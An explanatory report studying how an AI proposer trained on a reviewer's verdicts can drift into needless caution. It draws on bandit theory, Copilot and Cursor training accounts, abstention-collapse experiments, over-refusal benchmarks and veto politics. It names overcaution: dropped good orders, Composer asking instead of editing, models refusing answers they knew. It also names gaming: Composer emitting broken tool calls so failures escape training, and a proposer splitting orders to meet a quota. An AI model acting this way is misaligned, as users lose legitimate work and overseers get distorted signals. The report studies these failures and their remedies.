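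Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, contrast two mistakes in economic policy. A government that wrongly expects permanent inflation to help will try it, see the results and eventually stop, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail never tries it and so never finds out. The hot stove effect depends on the same asymmetry. In one of their examples, a government redistributes heavily and receives a payoff of 1.5. It believes that redistributing less would not increase investment and would lower its payoff to 1. People would actually invest more and its payoff would rise to 2, but nothing the government observes under heavy redistribution reveals this.

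Laboratory evidence suggests that such losses can be large. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much from not knowing which other offers would be accepted as responders lost by knowingly refusing money. But players typically had only about ten rounds, so these experiments provide little evidence of how long the losses would last.

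A proposer can get out of this loop by experimenting with untried moves or by reasoning about why others act as they do. For example, if its records gave lack of cold storage as the reason for the berry vetoes and a larger cold room then opened, a suitably designed model could infer, without first submitting a berry order, that the reviewer's answer might change.

### Changing one assumption at a time

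The ratchet arises because the proposer keeps judging each kind of proposal on a few recent verdicts, gets no verdicts on the kinds it drops, and never discards the vetoes that led it to drop them. The table shows the expected results after ten updates when one assumption changes, and the sections below explain each row.

| Change to the model | 20% kinds still proposed | Approvals | Vetoes | Effect on the ratchet |
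|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 556 | 27 | |
| Pool all past verdicts on each kind | 87% | 698 | 62 | Nearly stops it |
| Judge equally good kinds together | Almost 100% | 730 | 70 | Prevents it |
| Judge good and bad kinds together | 2% | 498 | 14 | Speeds it up |
| Reviewer relaxes after the tenth update | 28% | 569 | 13 | Slows it, but past drops cost more |
| Reviewer becomes stricter after the first update | 2% | 494 | 12 | Speeds it up |
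| Mild penalty for silence | 72% | 662 | 53 | Slows it |
| Train only on the latest round (long-run average) | 89% | 745 | 125 | Reverses it |

### Pooling all past data

If the proposer drops a kind only when vetoes make up at least 40 percent of all its verdicts so far, one unlucky round matters less as the record grows. A kind with a 20 percent veto rate has a 12.1 percent chance of being dropped after the first round. To be dropped at the second update, it needs at least eight vetoes in twenty verdicts, and only 0.9 percent of these kinds survive the first update and are dropped at the second. Over unlimited time, the proposer loses about 13.2 percent of them. Pooling verdicts therefore almost stops losses after the first update, but it doesn't bring back the kinds already lost.

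A long memory also makes the proposer slower to respond when a kind gets worse. If the reviewer's chance of vetoing a kind rises from 20 to 60 percent after ten rounds, the pooled average takes about ten more rounds to reach the cutoff. The original rule would probably drop the kind after one more round.

*Predator or provider?* describes a similar trade-off in simulated animals that learn about people. When some people were dangerous, animals that gave more weight to recent encounters were more likely to end up avoiding all people. Once they did, they could not learn that most people were harmless.

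### Generalizing from similar kinds

Proposers rarely treat each kind of order separately, since verdicts on lemons may also be evidence about limes. If the model correctly groups ten kinds that are each vetoed 20 percent of the time, it can judge them together on 100 verdicts per round. The chance that 40 or more of those verdicts are vetoes is about four in a million, so the ratchet practically disappears.

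Grouping good kinds with bad ones has the opposite effect. Suppose the proposer sorts the 20 and 60 percent kinds into ten families, each with three 20 percent kinds and two 60 percent kinds, and keeps or drops each family as a whole. A family's average veto chance is 36 percent, which is close enough to the cutoff that the proposer has a 31 percent chance of dropping it each round. Only 2 percent of families remain after ten rounds.

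*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that generalizes in this way when it proposes changes to an industrial recommender. It records why each experiment failed, along with the users affected, the business objective and the type of change. If a boost for infrequent users hurt retention, the system treats the same combination as high-risk in future proposals. It can still probe such combinations carefully, and recording the cause of each failure may help it avoid generalizing too far.

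People also generalize too far. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) shows experimentally that people who attend selectively to some features can form false beliefs that persist despite long experience. Several measures that should have helped did not prevent this. A proposer could similarly learn that the reviewer dislikes berries when she objects only to large quantities of them.

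Generalization can also lead a proposer to resume a kind of proposal it had dropped. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when a greedy learner, which always picks the option it currently rates best, recovers from a mistake. The learner has a set of possible reward functions, each giving an average reward for every option. A decoy is a function in this set that correctly predicts an inferior option's reward but wrongly ranks that option best. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, it has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the inferior option forever. If no decoy exists, its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

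Their learner picks one option at a time, but the idea also applies to a proposer choosing whether to submit or withhold a kind of order. Withholding has a known reward of zero. The false belief that large berry orders lose money is a decoy, because it correctly predicts the reward from withholding them.

Knowing how kinds of orders are related can rule out the decoy. Suppose the model correctly assumes that the chance of a veto is proportional to order size, and the true figure is 1 percent per crate. A false estimate of 60 percent for 20-crate orders then implies 15 percent for five-crate orders. If the proposer still submits five-crate orders, only 5 percent of them will be vetoed. Retraining will lower the estimate for 20-crate orders to 20 percent, and the proposer will submit them again. But if the model allows for a problem that affects only large orders, such as a lack of cold storage,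 verdicts on small orders are no longer enough to correct the estimate for large ones.

Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning fails in almost all instances of several common problems, including those where rewards follow a linear formula. But it can succeed on these linear problems if the circumstances of each decision vary enough. A proposer that sees many combinations of price, stock and season may therefore recover from mistakes that a proposer with a fixed menu of orders would keep making.

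### A reviewer whose standards change

If the reviewer relaxes, the proposer is less likely to drop the kinds it still submits, but it misses more approvals by not submitting those it has already dropped. Suppose all veto chances halve after the tenth update, to 1, 10 and 30 percent. Each remaining kind that had a 20 percent veto chance now has only a 1.3 percent chance of being dropped per round. All 100 kinds are now acceptable, including the twenty that the proposer was right to drop, and proposing them all would bring 905 approvals per round. The proposer gets only 569, so its shortfall has grown from 174 to 336.

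The reviewer might instead become stricter because the proposer has improved. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to reject more of the ethically ambiguous ones. Participants who saw a steady share of unethical proposals did not. In a similar experiment on judging whether dots were blue, the effect persisted even when the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

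A proposer that drops the kinds of proposals vetoed 60 percent of the time also makes bad proposals rarer. If the reviewer responded by vetoing 30 percent of proposals in the kinds previously vetoed 20 percent of the time, the proposer would lose 35 percent of them per round. The 30 percent is an assumption, and people playing a role in an experiment may behave differently from an experienced buyer.

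Rarity can also make people more lenient. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people who search for rare targets typically report fewer of them, and that the direction of the effect can depend on whether they receive feedback after each judgment. A reviewer who became more lenient would slow the ratchet but also approve more bad orders.

Standards can drift for other reasons too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), human raters compared answers from pairs of AI models. Seventeen of eighteen unchanged models received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.4 percentage points per month. A similar rise in vetoes would speed up the ratchet even if the proposer's orders were as good as before.

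### A penalty for silence

An engineer can make the proposer less cautious by penalizing it for every opportunity it does not use. Let the penalty be s, measured in approvals. Submitting an order with veto chance p scores (1 − p) − 1.5p = 1 − 2.5p on average, and withholding it scores −s. The proposer should therefore submit the order if p is below (1 + s)/2.5.

A penalty of 0.25 raises the cutoff to 50 percent, so the proposer drops a kind only after five vetoes in ten. Each round, it then loses 3.3 percent of the kinds that have a 20 percent veto rate, instead of 12.1 percent. But it also takes longer to drop the bad kinds. About 17 percent of the kinds that have a 60 percent veto rate survive the first update, compared with 5 percent under the original rule. With a penalty above 1.5, the proposer would never drop anything and would keep receiving 190 vetoes per round.

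The penalty can partly reverse the ratchet if the engineer introduces it later and lets the proposer reconsider dropped kinds. Of the 20 percent kinds the proposer had dropped, about 73 percent were dropped after exactly four vetoes, so they fall below the new cutoff and return. About 12 percent of the dropped 60 percent kinds also return. This recovery happens only once, and the ratchet then continues at the slower rate.

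A minimum number of proposals per round would have a more lasting effect, because the proposer would have to bring back dropped kinds whenever it fell short. A later section discusses this retesting. The proposer might avoid it, though, by splitting one lemon order into two, which would meet the minimum without producing verdicts on the dropped kinds.

### Proposers that forget or repeat themselves

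The original rule uses a kind's latest ten verdicts, however old they are. If the engineer instead trains the proposer only on the latest round's records, the old vetoes drop out of its training data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the same problem in AI agents that learn by trial and error from a store of recent experience. Once their past disasters are no longer in the store, the agents stop avoiding the actions that caused them.

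Suppose the proposer gives any kind without recent verdicts the average estimate for the kinds it still submits. That average is below the cutoff, so every dropped kind returns after one round away. In the long run, the distributor averages 745 approvals and 125 vetoes per round, for a net value of 557. This is better than the 516 the ratchet reaches after ten updates, but worse than the 601 after the first update because the reviewer has to keep vetoing the same bad kinds.

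Proposers built on language models may repeat rejected ideas even when shown the rejections. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, had three models propose changes to an AI agent that operates phone screens. In each round, a model named one of 40 possible edits, and the program kept the edit only if it raised the agent's accuracy by more than two percentage points. The models could see which recent edits had failed. In a separate test with mostly random rejected edits, two models never proposed one and the third rarely did. But in the full process, between 28 and 63 percent of valid proposals repeated a combination the program had already tested.

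In the full process, the models had chosen the rejected edits themselves, and they still favoured those edits when the researchers removed the history. The rate of repeats was 16 percentage points lower when the researchers added a sentence identifying which edits had been rejected or were already in use than when they gave a neutral list of the same edits.

These models read about their failures in the prompt and were not retrained on them, and an automatic test replaced the human reviewer. Repeating an edit was useless because the program reused the earlier result. A human reviewer might give a different verdict the second time, so repeating rejected proposals could help a proposer discover that it had given up on a good kind of order. If the engineer adds a filter that blocks every rejected kind, the reviewer no longer sees these repeats, and the proposer can no longer discover its mistake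 this way.

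## Evidence from AI systems trained on approval and rejection

The model with 100 kinds of order shows how caution could build up in a proposer, but its numbers are invented. The closest real systems are coding assistants, which suggest changes to a program for a developer to accept or reject. No published study seems to have followed one through many rounds of retraining, but GitHub and Cursor have described what happened when they trained their own assistants.

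### Copilot's edit suggestions

GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions propose code changes while a developer types. She can accept, ignore or hide each suggestion. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (November 2025) explains how GitHub trained the model.

The first version learned from pull requests, which are finished changes that developers submit for review. It was too cautious, as it tended to leave unfinished code alone and often suggested nothing. It also did worse than an ordinary language model.

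A likely cause of the first model's caution is that pull requests show only finished code, so the model wasn't trained on half-typed lines. Pull requests also contain almost no examples in which the right action is to make no edit, but that gap probably didn't cause the caution, since a model that rarely sees such examples should suggest too many edits. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) reports this problem in a later Copilot model that predicts where in a file the developer will edit next. That model suggested too many jumps because its training data had too few examples of staying put, and adding more of them helped. The first model hadn't learned from anyone's rejections, so it is not an example of the ratchet.

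GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code, trained a better model on those sessions, and released three major updates in 2025. The table compares each update with the version it replaced.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
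| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

The first three columns are GitHub's. The two totals come from multiplying these figures, for example 0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00 for acceptances in May. This assumes that GitHub measured acceptance and hiding per suggestion shown, which its account does not specify.

If so, developers accepted as many suggestions after the May update as before it and hid about a third fewer. After the November update, acceptances fell slightly and hiding again fell sharply. Both updates look worthwhile, although steady acceptances don't prove that the model withheld only bad suggestions. It may have withheld some good ones and offset them with better suggestions elsewhere.

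The May reduction was also GitHub's choice. Developers had complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub made the model offer fewer. The figures therefore show what deliberately limiting suggestions can achieve, but they are not evidence that a model gradually offers fewer on its own.

GitHub was also exploring a version that would become bolder or more restrained depending on whether each developer accepted, dismissed or ignored its suggestions. That would be much closer to the distributor's loop. Under a policy that took effect on 24 April 2026, GitHub also trains its models on data from individual Copilot users who have not opted out. Its list of this data includes outputs that users accepted or modified, but has no separate entry for rejected suggestions.

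Duvvur and colleagues further trained the model that predicts jumps, rewarding predictions that came close to where the developer's cursor actually went. The cursor moves whether or not Copilot suggests anything, so this model, unlike the distributor's proposer, can be scored even on suggestions that were withheld. After this training, developers wrote more code with the suggestions and rejected fewer of them.

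### How Composer learned to ask instead of edit

Cursor trains its suggestion model, Tab, on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25 percent. As with Copilot, the developers intended the model to hold back. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, which works out to about 1 percent more accepted suggestions.

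Cursor's coding agent, Composer, became cautious in a way its developers had not intended. It carries out tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training Composer on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

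Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1.5 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 50 percent chance of being good scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 on average, which is worse than a question, so training makes questions more common on tasks like this. That may be what users want when a request is ambiguous. With these rewards, the shift would also stop by itself, because an edit with a 90 percent chance of being good averages 0.75 and still scores better than a question.

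Composer's developers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less, and they stabilized editing by changing the reward. They say that a quirk in the original reward, which they don't describe, kept the incentive from ever reversing, and that editing would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward unchanged. A reward that penalized bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this property. Under such a reward, even an edit with a 99 percent chance of being good would be worth −0.015, slightly less than a question.

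This is the closest observed case of learned caution in a proposer, but its cause differs from the ratchet's. The distributor's proposer withholds good orders because its estimates are wrong and it receives no new verdicts to correct them. Composer's estimates of its own edits may have been accurate throughout, since the reward favoured asking questions regardless. Its users also kept sending requests, so the engineers could count how many led to an edit. The distributor's log contains only the orders the proposer submitted, so a similar decline would be harder to see.

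Another fault in Composer's training was more like selective labels, because the agent's own action determined whether its outcome counted. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor still had records of the broken calls and fixed the fault by including them as failures.

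Training for approval can also lead a system to make trivial proposals instead of none. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), a heavy focus on acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimize other measures too, including how many suggested characters developers accepted and kept.

### When all the verdicts agree

Some training methods learn nothing from verdicts that are all the same. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to one prompt and gives each a reward. It then calculates each answer's advantage:

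(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a proposer drafts 16 versions of an order, and the reviewer approves 12 and vetoes 4. With a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for a veto, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each approved draft has an advantage of 0.58 and each vetoed draft has an advantage of −1.73. If she approves all 16 or vetoes all 16, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

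*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes that if each draft has an independent chance p of approval, the chance that all G verdicts agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, this gives the following results.

| Chance of approval | Groups with identical verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 44.0% |
| 98% | 72.4% |

A proposer trained this way would learn from fewer groups as its approval rate rose, because more groups would have identical rewards. This does little harm if every draft in those groups deserved approval. But rewards are also identical when the proposer withholds all 16 drafts and each earns 0, so it cannot learn from that group that the reviewer would have approved some of them.

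*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a model trained on mathematics problems, with an automatic check of each final answer. The share of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising, which left fewer problems to learn from. The paper's remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups of attempts with identical rewards and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It was the last of several techniques added, so the gain might have been different in another order.

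*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filter discards the hardest and easiest problems without recovering anything from them, and instead samples more answers to difficult problems. When every new answer is wrong, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one of them with an earlier correct answer, if available. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a short trial run to predict which problems will keep producing mixed results. This improved accuracy in two small models. *EP-GRPO* (2026) still calls a principled solution an open challenge.

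The answers in a group may also all be correct or all be wrong but differ slightly in another reward, such as one for coding style. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the difference. If half the answers score 1.00 and half score 1.01, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half 1. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for omitting the division. Cursor also found that both the average result and the best of several attempts improved during training, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

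These studies mostly use automatic checks, which can easily score 16 answers. The distributor's reviewer judges each order once, so this exact problem would arise for the distributor's proposer only if the engineer used another program to imitate the reviewer's verdicts.

### Penalties that silence good answers

Penalties for errors can also make a model stop giving answers it would get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When λ = 1.5, this threshold is 60 percent, the same as for the distributor's orders.

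Let s be the probability that the model answers and q the chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is s[(1 + λ)q − λ]. If the model sets s by applying the logistic function to an adjustable number v, the slope of the expected reward with respect to v is

s(1 − s)[(1 + λ)q − λ].

With λ = 1.5 and q = 0.9, answering raises the expected reward, so the slope is positive. But the slope falls from 0.1875 at s = 0.5 to 0.00075 at s = 0.001, so a model that has almost stopped answering moves back toward answering about 250 times more slowly than one at s = 0.5. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull it back. Che and colleagues proved that this pull also contains the factor s(1 − s), so it weakens along with the reward's effect.

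They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using a mix of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and it was still close to zero after 8,000 steps. Yet when they forced the model to answer, it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time. All three runs gave the same result.

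Penalties on the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward's effect on those questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The model uses the same parameters for easy and hard questions, so training that discourages answers to the hard ones also discourages answers to the easy ones. This matches the earlier calculation, in which judging good and bad kinds of order together speeds up the ratchet. Che and colleagues also proved that a model with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse this way.

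The average reward can hide the problem, because it rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, and the training curve looks like progress. Discarding groups with identical rewards doesn't help, because it doesn't change the expected effect of the reward for a given number of sampled answers.

A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed into refusal within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, but then recovered on many of the easy questions. The researchers ran this test only once. They also built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and made the model choose between two fixed opening words, one for answering and one for refusing. Other studies have used similar rewards without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues attribute this partly to training data on which answering probably brings more reward than refusing, on average.

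Their own remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 percent to about 80 percent. The remedy would mean much more work for the distributor, whose reviewer would have to judge every possible order.

### Retraining on the outputs people choose

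A developer can also train the next model only on outputs that people like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. An image generator produces K pictures, a user picks one, and the next model learns only from the picks. The chance that the user picks a given picture is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, a number that represents how much users like it.

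When K is very large, each round multiplies a picture's share of the output by e^r and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. If two styles start out equally common and one has a reward 1 point higher, its share is 73 percent after one round and 99.3 percent after five. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

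where Var is the variance and r* is the highest reward available at the start. The guaranteed gain therefore shrinks as the outputs become more alike. Eventually only outputs with the highest reward remain, and the variance of the reward falls to zero.

In one set of experiments, an image classifier stood in for human users. It chose 2,500 of every 50,000 generated pictures, favouring those that looked most like aeroplanes, and over ten rounds the generator's output shifted heavily towards aeroplanes. When the classifier instead favoured the pictures it could identify most confidently, whatever they showed, some of the ten categories still became much more common than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

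Later work found limits to that protection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model from people who deliberately choose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change along with the model, which adds the risk that the preferences drift.

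A proposer trained only on approved orders would resemble Ferbach and colleagues' generator. Common, reliably approved orders would crowd out rarer kinds, even if the reviewer seldom vetoed those. Orders that staff placed without the proposer could serve the same purpose as the real pictures.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models whose parameters are publicly available. The table shows the results for four of them on one set of test prompts.

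| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety, and a model can have low rates of both failures. But the study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show how much of the over-refusal came from safety training. Most of the models are also well behind those that companies now offer.

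*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing models before and after safety training. The effect on refusals appears to depend on the training method. One method, R2D, made models refuse many more harmful requests, but often substantially more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones.

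*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that a classifier built to detect unsafe content usually understated over-refusal compared with a search for typical refusal phrases. The classifier doesn't flag needless refusals because they contain nothing unsafe.

Developers can correct over-refusal by adding the missing examples themselves. The training data in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) include harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, paired with helpful answers. Developers can add these examples because they can write a harmless request and know that the model should answer it. The distributor's engineer could also write a large berry order, but would still need the reviewer to say whether she would approve it.

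## What a falling veto rate can and cannot show

To judge whether the proposer is improving, a manager at the food distributor can look at the veto rate, which the log already contains. In the first example, it fell from 10 percent of 800 orders to 4 percent of 750. If the verdicts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that fall is about 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. But a real fall can have several causes. The proposer may have learned the reviewer's standards or become too cautious. The reviewer may have become less attentive or more lenient. The work may also have become easier, as in a season when the distributor mostly reorders staples.

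### The parts of a veto rate

Call an order bad if a careful review, by the standards the distributor began with, would reject it. Let π be the share of bad orders among those the proposer submits, c the chance that the reviewer vetoes a bad order, and a the chance that she vetoes a good one. Then

veto rate = πc + (1 − π)a.

The table uses invented numbers. Every row after the first has a veto rate of 6 percent.

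| What happened | Orders submitted | Share bad (π) | Bad ones vetoed (c) | Good ones vetoed (a) | Veto rate | Bad orders approved | Good orders approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 20% | 20 | 780 |
| Proposer learned the standards | 833 | 4% | 90% | 2.5% | 6% | 3 | 780 |
| Proposer became too cautious | 400 | 4% | 90% | 2.5% | 6% | 2 | 374 |
| Reviewer became inattentive | 1,000 | 20% | 26% | 1% | 6% | 148 | 792 |
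| Work became easier | 1,000 | 4% | 90% | 2.5% | 6% | 4 | 936 |

When the proposer has learned the standards, the veto rate is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.06, and three bad orders get through. With an inattentive reviewer, the rate is 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.06, and 148 bad orders get through, more than seven times as many as at the start. With the cautious proposer, almost no bad orders get through, but the distributor loses half its good orders. The veto rate does not show that loss because it is a share of only the orders the proposer submits.

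The veto rate can also fall because the mix of orders changes, even if the proposer and the reviewer stay the same. Suppose the reviewer vetoes 2 percent of orders for staples and 38 percent of orders for seasonal goods. If half the orders are seasonal, the overall rate is 20 percent. If seasonal goods shrink to a ninth of the orders, the rate falls to 6 percent.

A steady veto rate is just as ambiguous. If the share of bad orders fell to 4 percent while the reviewer began vetoing 17 percent of good ones, the rate would stay at about 20 percent and would not show that the proposer had improved.

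### Influence without vetoes

A reviewer who rarely vetoes anything may still have a large effect on what the proposer drafts. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) reports that Sir Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, said public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the public's influence. Almost every day, officials discussed how Parliament and the public would react to a possible move, and they avoided moves they would have had to reverse. This kind of influence mostly operates "without any outward appearance of change".

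Friedrich's formal rule requires at least one observed reversal. If someone has forced a decision to change, they probably also influence many other decisions in the same setting. The fifty berry vetoes are such reversals. The rule gives much less reason to infer influence from a reviewer who has never vetoed anything, since she may be approving orders without reading them.

American presidential vetoes are a better-studied case. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. For very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20 percent. In the standard theory, Congress changes a bill in advance until the president will accept it, so vetoes occur mainly when Congress misjudges what he will accept or when both sides gamble on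 an override attempt. According to adambrown.info's reading notes on Cameron's 2000 book about veto bargaining, Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the bills it passed again after a veto.

Vetoes are also rare under unified government, when the president's party controls Congress and the two sides often agree anyway. Since 1950, presidents have issued about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress under unified government and more than 12 under divided government, excluding vetoes of minor private bills and vetoes that Congress had no chance to override. A low count could therefore reflect either strong influence or simple agreement. Cameron notes that the anticipation effect is hard to measure because every president has had the veto power, which leaves no president without it for comparison. The distributor's engineer can have a baseline if she keeps a copy of the original model. She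 can run it on this month's stock records and compare its drafts with the current model's. The differences show how far training on the verdicts has changed the drafts, but not whether the changes are still right.

A proposer anticipates vetoes using its beliefs about the reviewer, and those beliefs become outdated once the vetoes stop. Congress has other ways to update its beliefs. Presidents often threaten to veto a bill while Congress is still drafting it, and everyone knows when a new president takes office. After a veto of a major bill, Congress may also revise the bill and try again, which shows what the president will now accept. It usually abandons minor bills after a veto, partly because time for debate is scarce. A proposer that drops a kind of order after a few vetoes treats every order like a minor bill, and if it learns only from verdicts, it gets no threats or announcements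 either. Its veto rate stays just as low after the larger cold room opens, so the rate doesn't show that its once-correct beliefs about the reviewer are now wrong.

Counting vetoes also leaves out the changes a reviewer requires before approval. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* describes an ethics board that considered 329 research proposals from 2013 to 2015. The board rejected only 19 (6 percent), but it required revisions to 134 of the 302 it approved (44 percent). An advisory process had already screened and prepared these proposals, so even the revisions understate how much the board's standards shaped them. If the distributor's reviewer cuts an order from forty crates to ten and then approves it, the log should record the cut.

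### Do people miss errors when errors are rare?

As the proposer improves, the reviewer sees fewer bad orders, and she may become worse at catching the ones that remain. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found the effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

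An effect of this size could cancel most of the benefit of a better proposer. Suppose the share of bad orders falls from 20 to 4 percent and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 7 to 30 percent. She would then approve 12 bad orders per 1,000 submitted, down from 14, although the proposer submits only a fifth as many bad orders as before.

The effect also appears in experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. According to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the miss rate was 30 percent in clinical work and 12 percent in that session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since reading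 scans for an experiment differs from clinical work in other ways.

People can miss extremely rare targets much more often than less rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

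*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated a searcher's sensitivity (how well she can tell targets from other things) from her criterion (how much evidence she needs to report one). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Results also vary between studies, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, perhaps because its task was easy.

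It is uncertain how far these results apply to a reviewer of purchase orders. The experiments usually start with targets in about half of the images, and no useful proposer would begin with so many bad orders. Larger drops in prevalence produced larger shifts, so a fall from 20 to 4 percent should have a weaker effect than a fall from 50 to 1 percent. People searching images also miss some targets because they stop before looking everywhere, which should be less common with a purchase order because it has only a few fields. Habit, another cause of misses, probably does apply to purchase orders. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get used to making the same response and report too quickly that nothing is there.

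Even the direction of the effect depends on what feedback people get. In the earlier experiment by Levari and colleagues, people reviewing research proposals became stricter when unethical proposals became rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) helped to explain the conflicting results. In that study, 51 people judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent. They called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they were told after every dot whether they were right, and more when they weren't told. The researchers suggest that people with feedback notice how many of their mistakes are now false alarms and cut back, while people without it notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate.

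The distributor's reviewer is in a third situation. She learns when an order she approved spoils, but never learns whether an order she vetoed would have sold. Most of her feedback confirms her approvals, which may make her more lenient. But the only mistakes she sees are bad orders she approved, which may make her stricter. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

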